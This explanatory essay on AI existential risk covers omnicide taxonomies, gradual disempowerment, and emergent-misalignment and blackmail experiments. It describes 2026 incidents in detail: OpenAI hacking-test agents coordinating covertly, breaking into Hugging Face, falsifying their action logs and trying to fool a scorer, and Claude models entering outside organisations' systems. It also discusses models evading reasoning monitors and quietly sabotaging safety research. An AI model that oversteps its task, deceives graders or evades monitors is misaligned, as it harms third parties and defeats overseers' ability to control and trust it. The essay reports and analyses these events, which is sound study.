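Extinction need not begin with a misaligned AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies routes to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all people, by who intends to kill: nobody, states, other institutions, individuals or AI systems. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2026. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he and Andrew Critch now run an institute that develops mathematical foundations for AI safety.

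The table summarises their example of each route.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | Do AI systems take control? | What kills people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, then take over the economy and politics | Yes, before most of the deaths | Starvation and pollution, as machines replace farms |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer every border violation with a larger attack | Only of the fighting | World war |
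| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a germ | No | Disease |
| Individuals | A small group rehearses a worldwide attack in a realistic simulation | No | The attack and the conflicts that follow |
| AI systems | A social-media AI obtains the code of a more general system, and the two take over | Yes, while many people are still alive | War, then use of living things as raw material |

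The five categories cover every possible case, because somebody either intends to kill or doesn't. They don't show how likely each route is. The stories are illustrations, not forecasts, and several have dates that already look too early, such as the one in which humanoid robots become commonplace in 2027.

Only the last route depends on a misaligned AI. In the other three, humans do the killing, and the AI systems may do exactly what their owners tell them. Perfect alignment with those owners would make the attacks more effective. Critch and Tsimerman count a war as intentional even if its planners meant to kill only some people and it escalated beyond their plans, much as the law treats a bystander's death as intentional when a murderer kills the bystander along with the target.

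The scenarios also differ in the order of events. When AI systems take control first, people live for a time without being able to decide what happens to them. In the scenario with murderous AI, the survivors lead pleasant lives, and some fall in love with the systems that entertain them. They don't notice that the machines are building an economy that doesn't need them. In the germ and terrorism scenarios, people could die out without any AI being in charge, so preventing an AI takeover would not prevent these deaths.

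"Almost all" also covers some outcomes short of extinction. If a disease killed 99.9% of people, about eight million would remain, and they might eventually rebuild. The same number of survivors would have a much lower chance of rebuilding if AI systems were in control and opposed to recovery.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if nobody intended to kill them, no AI system seized power, and every system did what its owner asked. This resembles Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, in which many harms weaken society until a shock destroys it. In the *Gradual Disempowerment* scenario, however, the economy might be booming the whole time.

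Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Another is that institutions need people. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and they spend much of it, so businesses do well by making what they want. Governments, even dictatorships, need taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

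AI could remove institutions' need for people. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to a competitor whose AI managers are faster and cheaper, and a country that limits military AI may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to replace people is sensible for whoever makes it, but together these decisions give institutions less reason to look after anyone. States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

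Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could shift the problem elsewhere. Citizens who once supported the state would depend on it, while the state would no longer need their work and could use AI to prevent protests. Culture might not protect them either. In the past, ideas that destroyed the communities holding them tended to die out too, but AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation without human believers.

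The early stages could look like success. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do every task. They call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, and the more severe one absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

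A hypothetical example shows how one can lead to the other. Suppose people receive 90% of all income and AI-run businesses that serve one another receive 10%. People's income grows by 2% a year and the businesses' income by 15%. After 30 years, people's income is 81% higher, but their share of the total has fallen to about 20% because total income has grown more than eightfold. If the price of farmland has risen as fast as total income, people's income will buy only 22% as much land as before. Those who own land may do well, but everyone else has to outbid companies that want it for solar panels and data centres.

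This process would end in extinction if people could no longer afford food or energy and had no power to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues consider that outcome plausible but not inevitable. The process would also have to continue for a long time without anyone stopping it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

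Kulveit and colleagues would count even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of the world's resources to its own purposes. People who were healthy, well fed and free to spend their days as they liked might not agree that a catastrophe had happened, but their good treatment would depend on institutions that no longer needed them. Oppressive governments have always needed human workers and police, and many fell when they lost both. A government that could replace its workers and police with machines might never face that danger.

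## What have failures of general-purpose models looked like so far?

The most serious known failures of general-purpose models are a few break-ins at companies in 2026, none of which lasted more than about two weeks. Researchers have also run experiments on whether a fault in one kind of behaviour spreads to others, a question that did not arise with narrow systems.

### One bad habit

A signal controller that learns to neglect the side street can only fail at controlling traffic, but a language model uses the same network for everything it does, so training that changes one behaviour can change others. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them.

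The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the new one did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026) of the research. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the new model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. Some of its philosophical answers said that AI should enslave humans, and other answers contained harmful or violent advice. The researchers named this emergent misalignment and found it in several models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

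To find the cause, Betley and colleagues varied the training examples.

| Training examples | Did misalignment spread to other subjects? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the holes not mentioned | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a computer security class | No |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Only when the trigger is present |
| Compliance with openly harmful requests | Not in the same broad way |

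The security-class examples also contained insecure code, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. Those examples differed by giving an innocent reason for it. A plausible reading is that the model learned to imitate an assistant that would quietly sabotage a user, and that such an assistant would also give bad advice about other things.

The last row rules out the simpler explanation that the training just wore away the model's safeguards. In the journal version, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared the insecure-code models with models that had learned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, but they behaved badly when nobody had asked for anything harmful. The trigger experiment is more worrying for anyone who tests models, because *Emergent Misalignment* found that the misalignment stayed hidden from a tester who didn't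 know the trigger.

A model can learn a general fault from examples that a narrow one would also fit. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn the narrow fault instead, but only when training adds a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The general fault fitted the training examples better and survived small disturbances better, so ordinary training will tend to find it first.

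These experiments show that a fault can spread, but they give little evidence of how often this happens by accident, because the researchers made the training examples faulty on purpose and chose the questions. About four-fifths of the answers were still acceptable. A model whose output states that AI should enslave humans has not taken any step towards doing it.

### Good behaviour can spread too

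Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent such behaviour and carry over to other situations.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training a model on good responses to similar dilemmas reduced its blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%.

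Another approach used training examples that were less like the test. In these, a human user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases like the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. The advice examples seemed to teach the model something more general.

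skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why* quotes Anthropic's report that, by May 2026, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But newer Claude models still broke into real companies' computers that year, so the good behaviour did not extend to every situation. Anthropic reports that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, although the break-ins were more serious cases of faults it had seen before.

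These results are compatible. Both good and bad behaviour sometimes spread from a small amount of training and sometimes don't, and developers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

### Wrong goals or random errors?

A model that gives a sinister answer one time in five and an ordinary one the rest of the time isn't pursuing anything very steadily. Hägele and colleagues, who found that random errors made up a larger share of the total as models worked for longer, measured steadiness with a standard formula from statistics:

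error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed on each attempt. In an invented example with ten tests, model A always fails the same one, while model B fails each test on a random 10% of attempts. Both fail 10% of the time, but A's incoherence is 0 and B's is 0.9. Running the model again will probably fix a given failure of B's, but never one of A's.

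Hard tasks take longer, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why long attempts were less coherent. Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same task and found that those that took more steps than usual were substantially more incoherent than those that took fewer, though about equally accurate.

Researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The networks apparently learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

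Averaging several attempts reduces the variance in a model's answers. With OpenAI's o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to the maximum of 32. An agent that acts in the world usually can't do this, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

The study's main weakness is its choice of tasks. Most had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believed the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect bias to dominate in capable models if the reward is wrong. The simulated car on the ramp is an example of this, because the larger networks parked it consistently.

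Incoherence is also a share of the error, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 10 units to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. The remaining unit of bias² could still be the dangerous part. The formula also measures only results, so an agent that tries to cheat on every attempt but uses a different trick each time would look incoherent, even though its aim never changed. Hundreds of agents behaved somewhat like this in July 2026.

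### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a program by using one particular flaw. Tens of thousands of agents worked in separate computer environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

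ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the intended flaw. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

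The agents were trying to get a good score. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret data for any task, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scoring program would read the records of their work and disqualify them for getting the data the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never set up a check of those records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

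Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All of these entries were small tests, though METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

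OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process its datasets. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and administrator access to part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Its staff had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials.

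The correction was slow, considering how many warnings there had been:

- **12 May:** an agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a file, and by the next day others have found such notes.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raises an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advise that there is no need to stop the test.
- **4 July:** the agents' activity crashes the software store. OpenAI takes it offline the next day and finds that agents had gained administrator control of it.
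- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents set up new message boards the following day.
- **11 July:** the agents break into Hugging Face.
- **12 July:** many of the agents stop at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR could not establish why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face locks out the rest.
- **19 July:** another alarm goes off at OpenAI, where agents have by now taken control of some of the company's own research computers.
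- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and begins shutting the tests down.

Hugging Face therefore ended the attack on its own systems in about two days, but OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its agents were responsible. The problem had lasted ten weeks, counting from the first note.

Hugging Face also used AI in the repair, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

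METR's account has its own limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential material. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions without a note in the text. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

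About 95% of the agents ran on the other model, an internal one OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July. It later built a test based on the incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never did so. This is a large improvement in the behaviour the test measures, but OpenAI also found that, when testers told them to, models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning.

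### Claude on the open internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems without permission. It found a fourth incident in August. A wider search of about 481 million records turned up nothing else as serious. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.)

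All four incidents happened during hacking exercises from the same outside company. The instructions described a fictional target and told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The table summarises Anthropic's September assessment.

| Model | What it did | How it treated its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | As a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |
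| Internal research model | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations | As a complete copy of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | As real, but part of the exercise, because the company shared a name with the fictional target |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has studied this incident less closely |

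The damage could easily have been greater. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. The public repository removed the first malicious package within an hour, and the session ran out of time while Mythos 5 was preparing another. The research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the chance of stopping were the same for every further ten actions, and independent each time, the model would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

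In all four cases, Claude was trying to finish the exercise. Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no hidden goal, attempt to conceal anything or cooperation between agents. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled its surroundings as real in about 1% of its actions. A plain statement that a server was on the public internet always stopped the model from publishing the package by the route it had planned, but less direct evidence made little difference.

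Instructions also lost their effect quickly. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic had more success telling the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target. Some of this harm may therefore have been easy to prevent.

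Anthropic also tested its monitoring tools on the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's conclusion that everything was simulated. In a recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the recreation.

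Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, but the attacks took longer to discover. Anthropic found the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 about seven months after it happened in January 2026.

### Poor work on safety research

Poor work on safety research may go unnoticed, unlike a break-in, which leaves traces that the victim can find. During METR's investigation, a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol summarised the actions of another agent, which had used stolen credentials to propose malicious changes to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and had given the changes a harmless-sounding description. The summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR called the summary substantially misleading, but had no specific evidence that the model had deliberately played down the behaviour.

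A model that did this on purpose would be a more serious problem. Suppose a model did slightly worse work whenever it disapproved of a piece of safety research, and didn't say so. This would be bias in Hägele and colleagues' sense, because random error would not make the quality of the work depend on its purpose. An open refusal would do less harm, because the researchers would know to do the work another way.

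Poor results from a model used as a research assistant don't raise suspicion, because research often fails. A team that relied on such a model might drop a good idea for making AI safer and never learn that it would have worked.

### How the incidents bear on existential risk

The strongest support for the argument comes from the Hugging Face incident. To score well on a test, the agents acquired passwords, computers and control over other people's systems, which nobody had asked them to do. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, and unlike in the hide-and-seek game, it appeared despite barriers that OpenAI had built to prevent it. The agents also tried to falsify records, which shows that a model may try to deceive whatever is grading it. However, both the OpenAI and the Claude agents were doing hacking exercises with safeguards turned off, so breaking into computers was not very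 different from what people had told them to do.

The later steps have much less support. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system with goals of its own that would fight to keep them. The agents in these incidents pursued tasks that would soon end, and none is known to have tried to outlast its test. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one told the others that a password no longer worked. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

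Replacing passwords and shutting down programs was enough to contain the models of 2026, which is reassuring about those models. It is weaker evidence about the systems the argument concerns, which could foresee and prevent such measures. The record is also biased, because people can only report the failures they have found. Anthropic searched widely, so it is less likely to have missed similar break-ins, but a model that deliberately did slightly worse work would be much harder to find.

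Carlsmith hoped that smaller accidents would give people warning, but the record is mixed. OpenAI had clear signs of trouble in June, but it restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over its software store. It withdrew the model responsible after the break-in, and both companies added monitoring and tests for the behaviour they had missed, but only after other companies had been harmed.

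## What do surveys of AI researchers find about existential risk?

No one can work out how likely an unprecedented disaster is from past AI incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, so several groups have asked experts for estimates. Researchers who publish at leading AI conferences typically put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable at about 5%. People who work on AI safety give much higher figures, while forecasters with good track records have given much lower ones. When asked to name their greatest worry, few AI researchers mention extinction.

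### A median of 5%

The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that first surveyed the field in 2016. In October 2023, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 people answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that each respondent got one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or deadline they specified.

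| Cause and deadline in the question | People who answered | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

For the question about AI advances with no deadline, the mean answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would produce the same two figures. If the highest answer were 11% instead of 63%, the mean would fall but the median would still be 5%. A headline that gives only one of these figures hides how much the respondents disagreed.

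The median estimate for extinction from loss of control was 10%, twice the 5% median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random allocation should have made the groups similar. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. The difference is also smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for loss of control, and that small difference doubled the median because it crossed 50%.

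Almost everyone also answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, perhaps because people assign less to the worst case when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

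The extinction questions also cover severe disempowerment, so it would be wrong to report any of these results as a 5% chance of extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divided their answers between the two outcomes, though some of the respondents' written comments suggest that literal extinction was a small part.

The respondents also had doubts about the route to disaster that Carlsmith describes. They rated how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance.

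Their forecasts were also inconsistent on less dramatic questions. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years, though they think the wording of the questions may explain some of it.

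### Asking for a worry

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 survey responses, 3,718 of which answered this question. They sorted the answers into 51 categories. The table shows some of the most common categories and those closest to existential risk.

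| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

More researchers were worried about hype than about extinction. The 3.4% depends partly on how the team divided the categories, because someone who worries about losing control of AI may well have a catastrophe in mind. The last four rows add up to 10.4%, which is an upper limit for the group because one answer could go into as many as three categories and some of these answers were not about catastrophe. A large majority of the researchers had other worries.

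This is consistent with the 2023 survey. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending human control of the world, be almost certain that it will spread false information, and name false information as the greater worry. The 2023 respondents seem to have thought this way. Of the 1,345 who were asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, the highest share for any scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh out of eleven for extreme concern.

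The UCL survey also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a small chance of disaster, as many of the optimists in 2023 did.

Beliefs about what AI can become explain some of the disagreement. Among the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24% disagreed, though respondents decided for themselves what the term meant. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%.

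The researchers gave these answers more than two years ago, before companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and well before AI agents broke into other companies' computers.

### Who replied

The UCL team invited 99,516 people, selected at random from those who had recently written papers. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but it analysed responses from 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts contacted roughly 20,000 people in 2023, and about 15% took part.

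Neither response rate is unusual for a survey of this kind, but both are low enough that the respondents may not represent everyone invited. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If 16% of the researchers who held this view replied, but only 12% of the others did, the two groups would be about equal in size among everyone invited. A larger difference would put the true median below 5%. A modest difference in response rates could therefore change the median, but it could not make the concern rare among the researchers invited.

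To prevent this, AI Impacts offered payment, sent reminders and described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction irritated them. In the most persuasive check, the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because of a strong interest in AI safety.

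The UCL team did not pay its respondents, and AI Impacts criticises the team for not reporting any attempt to measure what kinds of people declined. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that the people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Their open question steers respondents less towards any particular worry, but researchers tired of hearing about extinction may have been especially willing to answer it.

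Some surveys aren't designed to represent the whole field. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, and none gave less than 5%. The organisers mostly invited people who already took these risks seriously, so the results describe that community, not AI researchers in general. The attendees had also thought about the subject for longer than most people, but a survey can't establish whether their concern came from studying the risk or led them to study it.

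The summit question did not mention AI as the cause, so deaths in a nuclear war counted too. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment meant, so two people who expected the same future could give very different numbers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

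Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about a possible intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one, faster each time. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

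That is a striking share, but the interviewers had invited 182 people. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten more through professional contacts and recommendations. Talking about automated research for an hour also makes people more likely to mention it. The reasons people gave are more useful than the count. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The most frequent concerns were the concentration of power and rapid progress in secret, and 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable systems for internal use.

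The effects of selection and wording are clearest in a survey of the audience at a public lecture. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted one of the AI Impacts questions for people who had come to hear Soares talk about *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* at Harvard. They told the audience to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges as answers. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people was 40% to 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' 2023 figure. Afterwards it was 60% to 80%.

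Few of these people were AI researchers, and they had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. The answer ranges may also have affected the results, because a single option at the end of the list covered every estimate below 5%, whether 4% or one in a million. An hour of talk and discussion raised the mean estimate by about six percentage points. Of 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

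### Did the questions suggest the answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, 2024). In particular, some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

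He was right that the question on long-run outcomes makes that assumption. The three extinction questions don't, and their medians were at least as high, so the assumption can't be the main source of the 5%. People might still give lower figures, or none, if nobody had suggested extinction to them.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts later added that people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried, and that the answers disprove this even if they are poor forecasts. This is a good reason to run the survey but a much weaker one to trust the number. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and AI Impacts agrees that there is little reason to think their forecasts are highly reliable.

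Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. The question about losing control does name a cause, though only vaguely. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers would be less likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

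Scientific American also reported concern about the survey's funding, some of which came from organisations that had supported campaigns on AI's existential risks. AI Impacts says that funding was easy to find, so it had little reason to please any particular funder, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

The UCL team objects to asking researchers for probabilities because this treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team wanted to learn how people close to the technology saw its risks, not to collect predictions. This avoids false precision, but it also means the 3.4% doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. If every researcher put the chance at 5% and worried more about something else, the survey would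 have recorded no concern about extinction.

Yes-or-no questions give yet another impression. Another survey, in 2022, asked researchers who had published at language technology conferences whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed. Someone who thought the chance was 5% might have answered either way, depending on how they interpreted "plausibly".

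### Why forecasters gave lower figures

A forecasting tournament in 2022 brought subject experts together with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. The table compares these figures with those from the other surveys.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
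|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at AI conferences and in one journal | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 5% |
| AI safety and existential-risk leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
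| Harvard audience, before the talk | 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The two lowest figures come from the tournament, which asked the narrowest question because it covered only extinction. This can't explain why the superforecasters and the AI experts differed, since both groups were estimating the same thing. The superforecasters may have been better at judging probabilities, or the AI experts may have understood the technology better.

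When the organisers later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts, they found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. If the superforecasters' 0.38% was based partly on expecting slow progress, it deserves less weight. The results don't prove that the more worried experts were right, because people who did well on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others.

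People also find very small probabilities hard to express. In a related experiment, the researchers gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than with the ordinary wording. A million times lower than 5% is 1 in 20 million.

If this effect is general, a reply of 5% may mean little more than "unlikely but possible". AI Impacts doubts that the effect is general, because as far as it knows only one experiment has found it. People who meant a tiny probability could also have answered 0% or 1%, and many respondents in 2023 gave 10% or more, which would be a strange answer from someone who meant one in 20 million. These points are reasonable, but they don't show which of the two wordings comes closer to what people believe.

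### How the estimates change with capability

Most surveys ask about AI in general, so it is unclear how capable an AI each respondent imagines. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, gave its members specific scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

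Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports an expert panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, today over 800 million people, within five years. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
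| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the risk of catastrophe from all causes | About 30% | 67% |
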